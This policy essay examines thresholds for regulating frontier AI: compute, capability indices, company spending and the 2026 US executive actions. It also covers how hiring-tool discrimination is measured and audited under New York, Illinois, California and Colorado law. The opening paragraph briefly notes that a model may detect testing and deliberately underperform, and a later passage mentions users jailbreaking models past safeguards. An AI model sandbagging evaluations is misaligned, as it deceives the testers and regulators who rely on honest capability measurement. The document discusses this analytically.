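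A model may also refuse to answer, or detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse. Refusals are easier to deal with. Developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that they can measure the underlying abilities, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. Removing safeguards won't necessarily stop a model from deliberately doing worse. Developers currently want high scores because they attract customers. If a high score brought legal duties, a developer near the threshold would prefer a lower one, and the developer would control both the model's training and much of the testing.

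It is also unclear how well a general score reflects practical ability, let alone danger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index doesn't really measure capability, because nobody has shown that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in ability. A rise from 150 to 170 may therefore be a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 130 to 150. That makes it hard to justify any particular score as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

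A fixed score would cover more models over time, as a fixed amount of compute does. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores 138.8, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models a year earlier. The score does reflect what the small model can do, whereas a compute threshold would probably not cover it. But many small models have incomplete results or none. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI tests frontier models first. Developers can't easily fill the gap with their own figures. Anthropic's internal version of the index uses mostly private benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

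A regulator would probably do better with narrow tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding vulnerabilities in real software. These tests also saturate, and their scores depend on the same conditions, but a high score at least indicates something the law is meant to prevent.

### Deciding which models to test

Any capability trigger is partly circular, because a developer can't know whether the law applies to a model until someone has tested it. The law would therefore have to make developers test every model to find the few it is meant to cover. Testing also identifies those models late, since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

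Another concern is that a capability trigger could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their models, because finding one would bring them under the law. This matters a great deal because the public depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about their models.

The usual reply is to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. A developer then has to test any model above the compute threshold, whatever the results, which removes the circularity for those models. The developer also gains less from not knowing what its model can do, though it could still run weak tests. The problem remains for models below the threshold.

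Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously suggest that a law could apply to any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. This rule would not require testing every model, because the evidence could come from an outside researcher or an attack. It would often take effect too late to prevent the first harm, and it would not help against copies that people had already downloaded. But added to a compute threshold, it would give the American states a power they currently lack, similar to the Commission's power to designate models.

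### Regulating the company

Regulating models requires deciding what counts as training, which tests to use and when an upgraded model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these decisions by regulating the largest AI developers as companies. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American companies work at the frontier.

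A test based on spending would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is below the state laws' $500 million threshold. It would also avoid some difficult accounting, because spending on failed training runs, discarded data and abandoned experiments would count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring, internal security and the developer's other systems. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

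Some risks don't come from a single model. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model. A developer could run hundreds of small models as one system, each well below a compute threshold. It could also combine a highly autonomous model that can't provide sensitive information about pathogens with a weaker one that can. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, but don't endorse, a rule that would require companies to report regularly on major new abilities in any model they are training, storing or using, and to report major decisions between those reports. A developer then couldn't avoid disclosure by calling a new model a minor update.

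A law that uses a compute threshold can still have some of these advantages, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a law could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 partly follows this pattern, since it protects whistleblowers and covers risks from internal use.

A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such schemes to be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies, and they are probably right. The definition of research is a more serious weakness. Their sample wording counts only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. A conglomerate that also develops chips, robots and advertising software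 could argue for a long time about which projects qualify.

The proposal shares its main weakness with compute thresholds, which is that a company can build a strong model on the work of others while spending far less than the leading developers. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, though its total research spending was certainly higher. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that situation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Even then, they expect the leading companies to pose distinctive risks and so to need their own rules.

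### How the triggers compare

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, compares possible thresholds by when the developer can know the value, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these criteria to the main candidates.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | How easy to measure | Can outsiders verify it? | What it tends to miss |
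|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Easy for the developer | Partly, from chip records | Efficient and distilled models |
| Results of capability tests | After training | Hard, and sensitive to test conditions | Yes, with access to the model | Models nobody has tested well |
| Revenue or research spending | Before training | Easy, once the law defines it | Yes, from company accounts | Dangerous models from smaller companies |
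| Number of users or business customers | After release | Easy for hosted models, hard for downloaded ones | Partly, from company records | Dangerous models with few users |

Bommasani and colleagues considered generic company-level thresholds undesirable in most cases. Headcount is the clearest example, since a supermarket chain employs far more people than most AI developers. This criticism applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which uses spending on AI research, a much better targeted measure. Bommasani and colleagues saw promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations or a model's observed impact, but such thresholds come late and are difficult to apply. They recommended matching the trigger to the purpose of the law.

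### The government's response to Mythos

The US government began to focus on model capability in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos in April, and OpenAI announced its own cyber-capable system, GPT-5.5-Cyber. These models effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI policy, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*. Until then, the administration had concentrated on removing constraints on developers.

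It first expanded voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). When NIST announced an expansion of these agreements on 5 May, it said they allowed testing in classified environments and participation by experts from across government.

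On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly dropped an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

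Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licensing or permit system under this part of the order. President Biden's order used a less direct measure of danger, an interim compute threshold, but made reporting above it compulsory.

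Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion, through export controls. A Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

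The department was concerned that users could jailbreak the models by getting around their safeguards. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks.

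Officials issued the directive because they judged that two particular models combined dangerous abilities with inadequate safeguards, not because either model had crossed a threshold. They acted within days of the launch. A rule based on compute could not have singled them out for inadequate safeguards, because a jailbreak doesn't change a model's training compute. But Anthropic could not have predicted the decision from any published standard, and its customers lost access for more than two weeks.

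The voluntary system is also hard to predict. Officials finished the framework on time in early August, but the cyber benchmark and the threshold are classified, and the government shares the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy is useful because a developer can't train a model to do badly on a test it has never seen, and a published list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But the administration also decided not to publish the framework itself, which the order had not classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. A small developer can work out in a few minutes whether its next model will pass 10^26 operations, but it has to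 ask the government whether the model will be a covered frontier model under the order.

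## How discrimination by automated systems is measured and audited

A job applicant who thinks a hiring tool rejected her unfairly needs to know whether the tool passes people like her less often than others and, if so, whether the employer has a good reason. She can't learn either from the measures of compute, capability and company size that regulators use to find models that could do enormous damage.

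American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces most workplace civil rights laws, settled its first case about algorithmic hiring. The system automatically rejected all older applicants, as Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024).

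A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but screens out one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and exclude fewer people. A hiring model can have a disparate impact even if it has no information about race. If it learns from past records that people from certain neighbourhoods rarely got jobs, it may give everyone who lives there a low score.

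### The impact ratio

The usual measure of disparate impact compares how often different groups pass:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example fails this test and would have had to pass five more women to reach 0.80. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) quotes the EEOC calling it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.80 or win one with a ratio below it.

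### How the ratio can mislead

With few applicants, the ratio depends heavily on chance. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.70, but one more woman passing would raise it to 0.80. A tool that decided by fair coin toss would produce a ratio below 0.80, for one sex or the other, in about 46 percent of samples of this size, but almost never with a thousand men and a thousand women.

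In very large samples, the ratio of pass rates can look acceptable even when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If 5,000 of 10,000 men pass and 4,800 of 10,000 women do, the ratio is 0.96. But a gap that big would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, and 200 women may have lost an interview because of it. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance as well as the ratio.

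The result also depends on how the auditor groups the applicants. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool passes 50 White men, 50 White women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Women pass at 40 percent and men at 50 percent, for a ratio of 0.80. Black applicants also pass at 40 percent and White applicants at 50 percent. The tool therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule by sex and by race, but Black women pass at only 0.60 times the rate of each other group. Checking more combinations finds more such problems, but each combination contains fewer people, so more of the low ratios will be due to chance.

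A harder problem arises when the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group qualified for the job. In the following invented example, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants who pass | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 32 |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
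| Share of those passing who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 30% | 13% |

A qualified woman is as likely to pass as a qualified man, and a pass is equally likely to mean that the candidate is qualified for either sex. The tool is fair by those two measures. But the impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and an unqualified man is more than twice as likely to pass as an unqualified woman.

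Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless the tool stops passing unqualified people altogether. If b is a group's base rate, t is the share of its qualified applicants who pass, and p is the share of those passing who are qualified, then

share of unqualified applicants who pass = t × (1 − p)/p × b/(1 − b)

If t and p are the same for both groups but b differs, the result must also differ. Even a perfect tool, which passed every qualified applicant and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.67 in this example.

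The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by lowering the pass mark for women so that eight more pass, but federal law prohibits using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests. The employer would have to change what the tool measures instead. That may be the right remedy anyway, because the "qualified" label depends on human judgment. If it comes from old performance reviews by managers who undervalued women, the difference in base rates partly reflects past discrimination.

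### New York City's Local Law 144

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, a purely harm-based rule and the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

New York City's law on automated employment decision tools covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The job must be based at least partly at an office in the city or, if remote, be attached to one. Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, but searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

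The city's rules define "substantially" narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In the first test case, the law would apply if the employer gave the résumé model's score a weight of 40 percent, and experience and references 30 percent each. It would no longer apply if the employer swapped the weights of the score and experience, even though the model and its scores would be the same.

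An employer who uses a covered tool must then do the following:

1. Get an audit every year from an independent auditor. Anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company is not independent. The city doesn't approve auditors. The vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure that it happened.
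2. Give the auditor data on real applicants. Employers who use the same tool can pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.
3. Publish a summary on its website. This must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, along with the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor can leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.
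4. Tell applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days beforehand.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for passing the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the law requires no specific action based on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply with Local Law 144, but it breaks the law if it publishes nothing, even if its tool treats all groups equally. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

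The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits and found further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). Age and disability, for example, are not covered.

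One of the prescribed calculations can hide a disparity that an employer's interview cutoff creates. When a tool gives scores rather than pass/fail results, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely interview as many as half of all applicants. Suppose men's and women's scores follow the same bell curve, except that the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women score above the median, so the audit ratio is 0.85. If the employer sets a cutoff that 10 percent of men pass, about 6.9 percent of women pass it, and the actual ratio is 0.69.

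### The missing audits

Wright and colleagues investigated whether employers were obeying the law by recruiting 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers, as if looking for work, in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

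The study can't show whether the 95 percent of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. They might not use any hiring software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might have an unpublished audit. Only the employer knows how much weight its staff give to a score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the findings may not apply well to warehouses or restaurants.

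The same discretion probably affected the results that employers did publish. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80, yet people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The law therefore discourages disclosure most when the results are bad, which is when applicants most need to see them.

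### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Low ratios were more common in this larger collection, with 53 percent of the audits containing at least one below 0.80. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted even if only one is low. All of the low ratios appeared in the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none in the comparisons of men with women.

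Missing data make even these figures doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city does not allow auditors to infer race or sex from other information, such as a name. Gerchick and colleagues therefore worked out how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S passed, and x applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between

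S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

Suppose the tool that passed 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women also assessed 30 people of unknown sex. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 35/130 (0.27) if they all failed to 65/130 (0.50) if they all passed. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.54 to 1.00. On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

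Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. One used test data with randomly generated applicant scores. In others, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Pooling made it hard to tell how much of an employer's published audit concerned its own applicants. Several employers appeared to have posted results from the same underlying analysis of tools made by HireVue, a hiring software vendor.

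### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's public hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

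The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. The department did very little to look for companies that had failed to publish a required audit, so the review doesn't show how common that was.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Few complaints could get through, so the lack of evidence isn't reassuring. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. An applicant usually can't tell whether software rejected her, let alone how much weight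 the employer gave its score, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. More inspectors would help find unpublished audits, but Local Law 144 would not allow them to make an employer change a tool with a poor ratio.

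### Testing language models, large and small

Researchers can use correspondence experiments to test for discrimination without waiting for employers to publish data. They submit applications that are identical except for a detail suggesting race or sex, usually the name, and compare the results. Economists have used this method for decades to test human recruiters. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applied it to language models assessing candidates for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender.

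*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested large commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and much smaller open ones, such as Gemma-2 27B. In earlier tests, simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work. Adding realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the best 10 percent of candidates, produced differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates. Models of all sizes favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. American employment law prohibits race and sex discrimination in either direction.

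The experiment shows why testing a model once, before release, can't establish that an employer's use of it is fair. The model's parameters didn't change between the simple prompt and the realistic one. The employer writes the prompt and chooses how many people to interview, and each choice can create or remove a disparity.

Training compute is even less informative about the small models that many employers use. A basic résumé scorer with a thousand parameters, trained by making ten passes through 100,000 past applications, would take about 6 billion operations under the 6ND formula. A phone can do that in about a second. The threshold in the state laws on frontier models is more than 10^16 times higher. Yet the scorer can reproduce any prejudice in those past decisions. A larger model might do better because it interprets unusual career histories more accurately, or worse because it has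 learned more associations with names. A regulator can't tell which from the model's size, so somebody has to measure the results.

### Mobley v. Workday

Under Local Law 144, only the employer is responsible, even if it rents the tool from a vendor. A federal case in California may decide whether the vendor can also be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed part of the hiring decision to its software.

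In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. She later refused to dismiss claims under California law, ruling that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

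Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and Workday says there is no evidence that these features scored or screened most of the 15,000. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

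The dispute has run into the same difficulties as the New York audits. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. A New York bias audit wouldn't have provided one either, because it covers only sex and race.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end that way, and what matters is whether older applicants did relatively worse where the features were on. But the argument that customers use the tools differently is serious, and it may persuade the judge that the applicants' claims are too varied to try together. Vendors could then be liable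 in principle, but few applicants could afford to sue them on their own.

### Illinois, California and the federal retreat

The Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB3773*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination based on a protected characteristic, but it does not require anyone to measure that effect. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for such characteristics and requires them to tell employees that they use AI. The law covers recruitment, promotion, training, discipline and dismissal, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*.

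An applicant in Illinois can file a charge with the state or go to court, according to *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The statute doesn't set an impact ratio or a minimum size of effect, though it lets the state's Department of Human Rights make rules. It doesn't exempt employers who give the tool's score less weight than something else, so changing the weights on paper wouldn't take a tool outside the law, though it can in New York. But if an employer never collects the figures, both it and the people it rejects may never learn that its tool has an illegal effect.

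Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems, including those run by an employer's agents. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. They don't have to test their tools for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good the testing was and how they responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to audit their tools honestly, whereas in New York publishing an audit mainly creates a legal risk.

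State laws matter more because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. This also weakened Local Law 144, which relied partly on employers' fear that the EEOC would act on a bad published ratio. The order did not repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring their own federal claims, but without the help of EEOC investigators, who could demand an employer's hiring records before anyone filed a lawsuit.

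## Duties for consequential decisions in Colorado and the European Union

An applicant who proves that a hiring tool discriminated has usually already lost the job. Colorado and the EU passed laws meant to prevent such harm. The laws list areas where a wrong decision can do serious damage, such as employment, credit and education, and require companies that build or use AI in these areas to look for problems in advance. Nobody has had to carry out these duties yet, because Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has postponed its duties until December 2027.

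### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a consequential decision as one with a material effect on whether a Colorado resident gets a service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result.

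The résumé-screening model in the first test case would clearly have been high-risk. Changing how much a tool's score counts can take the tool outside New York City's law, but it wouldn't have avoided Colorado's, because a score that counts for 30 percent can still decide who gets an interview.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For the résumé model, the main steps would have been these:

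1. The software firm tells the employer what kinds of data it trained the model on, what the model's known limits are, and how it tested for discrimination.
2. The employer sets up a risk-management programme, using a recognised framework such as the one published by NIST.
3. The employer completes an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It covers the model's purpose and data, the risks of discrimination, and what the employer has done about them.
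4. The employer tells applicants about the model before making a decision.
5. If it rejects someone, the employer gives the main reasons, explains how far the model contributed, and lets the applicant correct wrong data and appeal. A human must hear the appeal if that is technically feasible.
6. If the employer discovers that the model has discriminated, it tells the state attorney general within 90 days.

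In any enforcement action, a court would have presumed that a company following the act's requirements had used reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The act named no test for discrimination and set no minimum impact ratio, so each employer would have chosen its own method of checking. Employers would have published only a summary of their systems and of how they managed the risks. The attorney general could have demanded the full assessments, but the public could not have obtained them through a records request. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish their figures but not to act on them.

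### The lawsuit and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations. According to the National Law Review, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They could not agree on how to change it. In a special session in August 2025, they instead postponed its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Werner, 2024, updated version of *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*).

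On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to challenge the act, and the US Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). President Trump had already criticised the act in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, writing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

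The president's objection has some basis, since even a perfectly accurate hiring tool can have a low impact ratio. But the act covered only unlawful differences, and a low ratio isn't always unlawful.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes as having broad bipartisan support.

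The replacement does not take effect until 1 January 2027, which may be why some articles from June 2026 stated that the old act had begun to apply on 30 June. In practice, nobody had to comply with the old act, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls "never implemented" in *A view from DC*.

### What the 2026 act kept

The table compares the two acts. The right-hand column follows the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

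| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Role the tool must play | "Substantial factor": could change the outcome | "Materially influence": more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers | None |
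| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's contribution, data used | The tool's role, within 30 days, with more detail on request |
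| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Exempt from some duties, on conditions | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Colorado no longer gives companies a specific duty to look for discrimination. State and federal civil rights laws still prohibit it, but they mostly apply after it has happened. The old and new acts apply to the same sort of decision, but Colorado removed the part concerned with an outcome, namely whether a tool treated some groups unfairly. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new act shifts attention from the technology to real-world outcomes, but the change seems closer to the reverse.

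The remaining duties should help individuals more than groups. A rejected applicant will learn that software was involved and can ask for a review by someone who is trained, has the authority to overrule the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the score. She may discover that the tool had her employment dates wrong, but she won't learn that it passes women at 0.70 times the rate of men, because nobody has to calculate that ratio.

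The phrase "commercially reasonable" could limit the right to a review, although the cost shouldn't be high for most employers. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 5 percent of them ask for a review, at 20 minutes each the reviews would take about 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person.

Colorado's new act covers some simpler technology than its 2024 act did. The 2024 act applied to systems that infer how to produce an output, while the new one applies to anything that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce, for example, a score that guides a decision about someone. A fixed formula that gives tenants points for income and deducts points for late payments could therefore count, although ordinary spreadsheets don't.

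General-purpose chatbots fall outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and the terms of use prohibit that use. Suppose an employer pastes 200 résumés into a chatbot built on the large model in the second test case and asks for a ranking. The employer intends to use the answer in hiring, so the exemption probably doesn't apply, and the employer would then owe applicants the notices. But the AI company never sold the chatbot for that purpose, so it doesn't have to give the employer any documentation. The employer would have to explain the ranking while knowing little about how the model produced it.

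Colorado also clarified who is liable when the use of a tool violates existing discrimination law. Courts must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to each one's fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. A contract can't shift either company's liability for its own conduct to the other. This addresses the question in the Workday case more directly than federal law does. A vendor in Workday's position could still argue that its customers made the decisions, but that argument would be weaker if they had used the product as advertised.

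Colorado largely exempts some sectors. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law have few duties except when they hire staff, and insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

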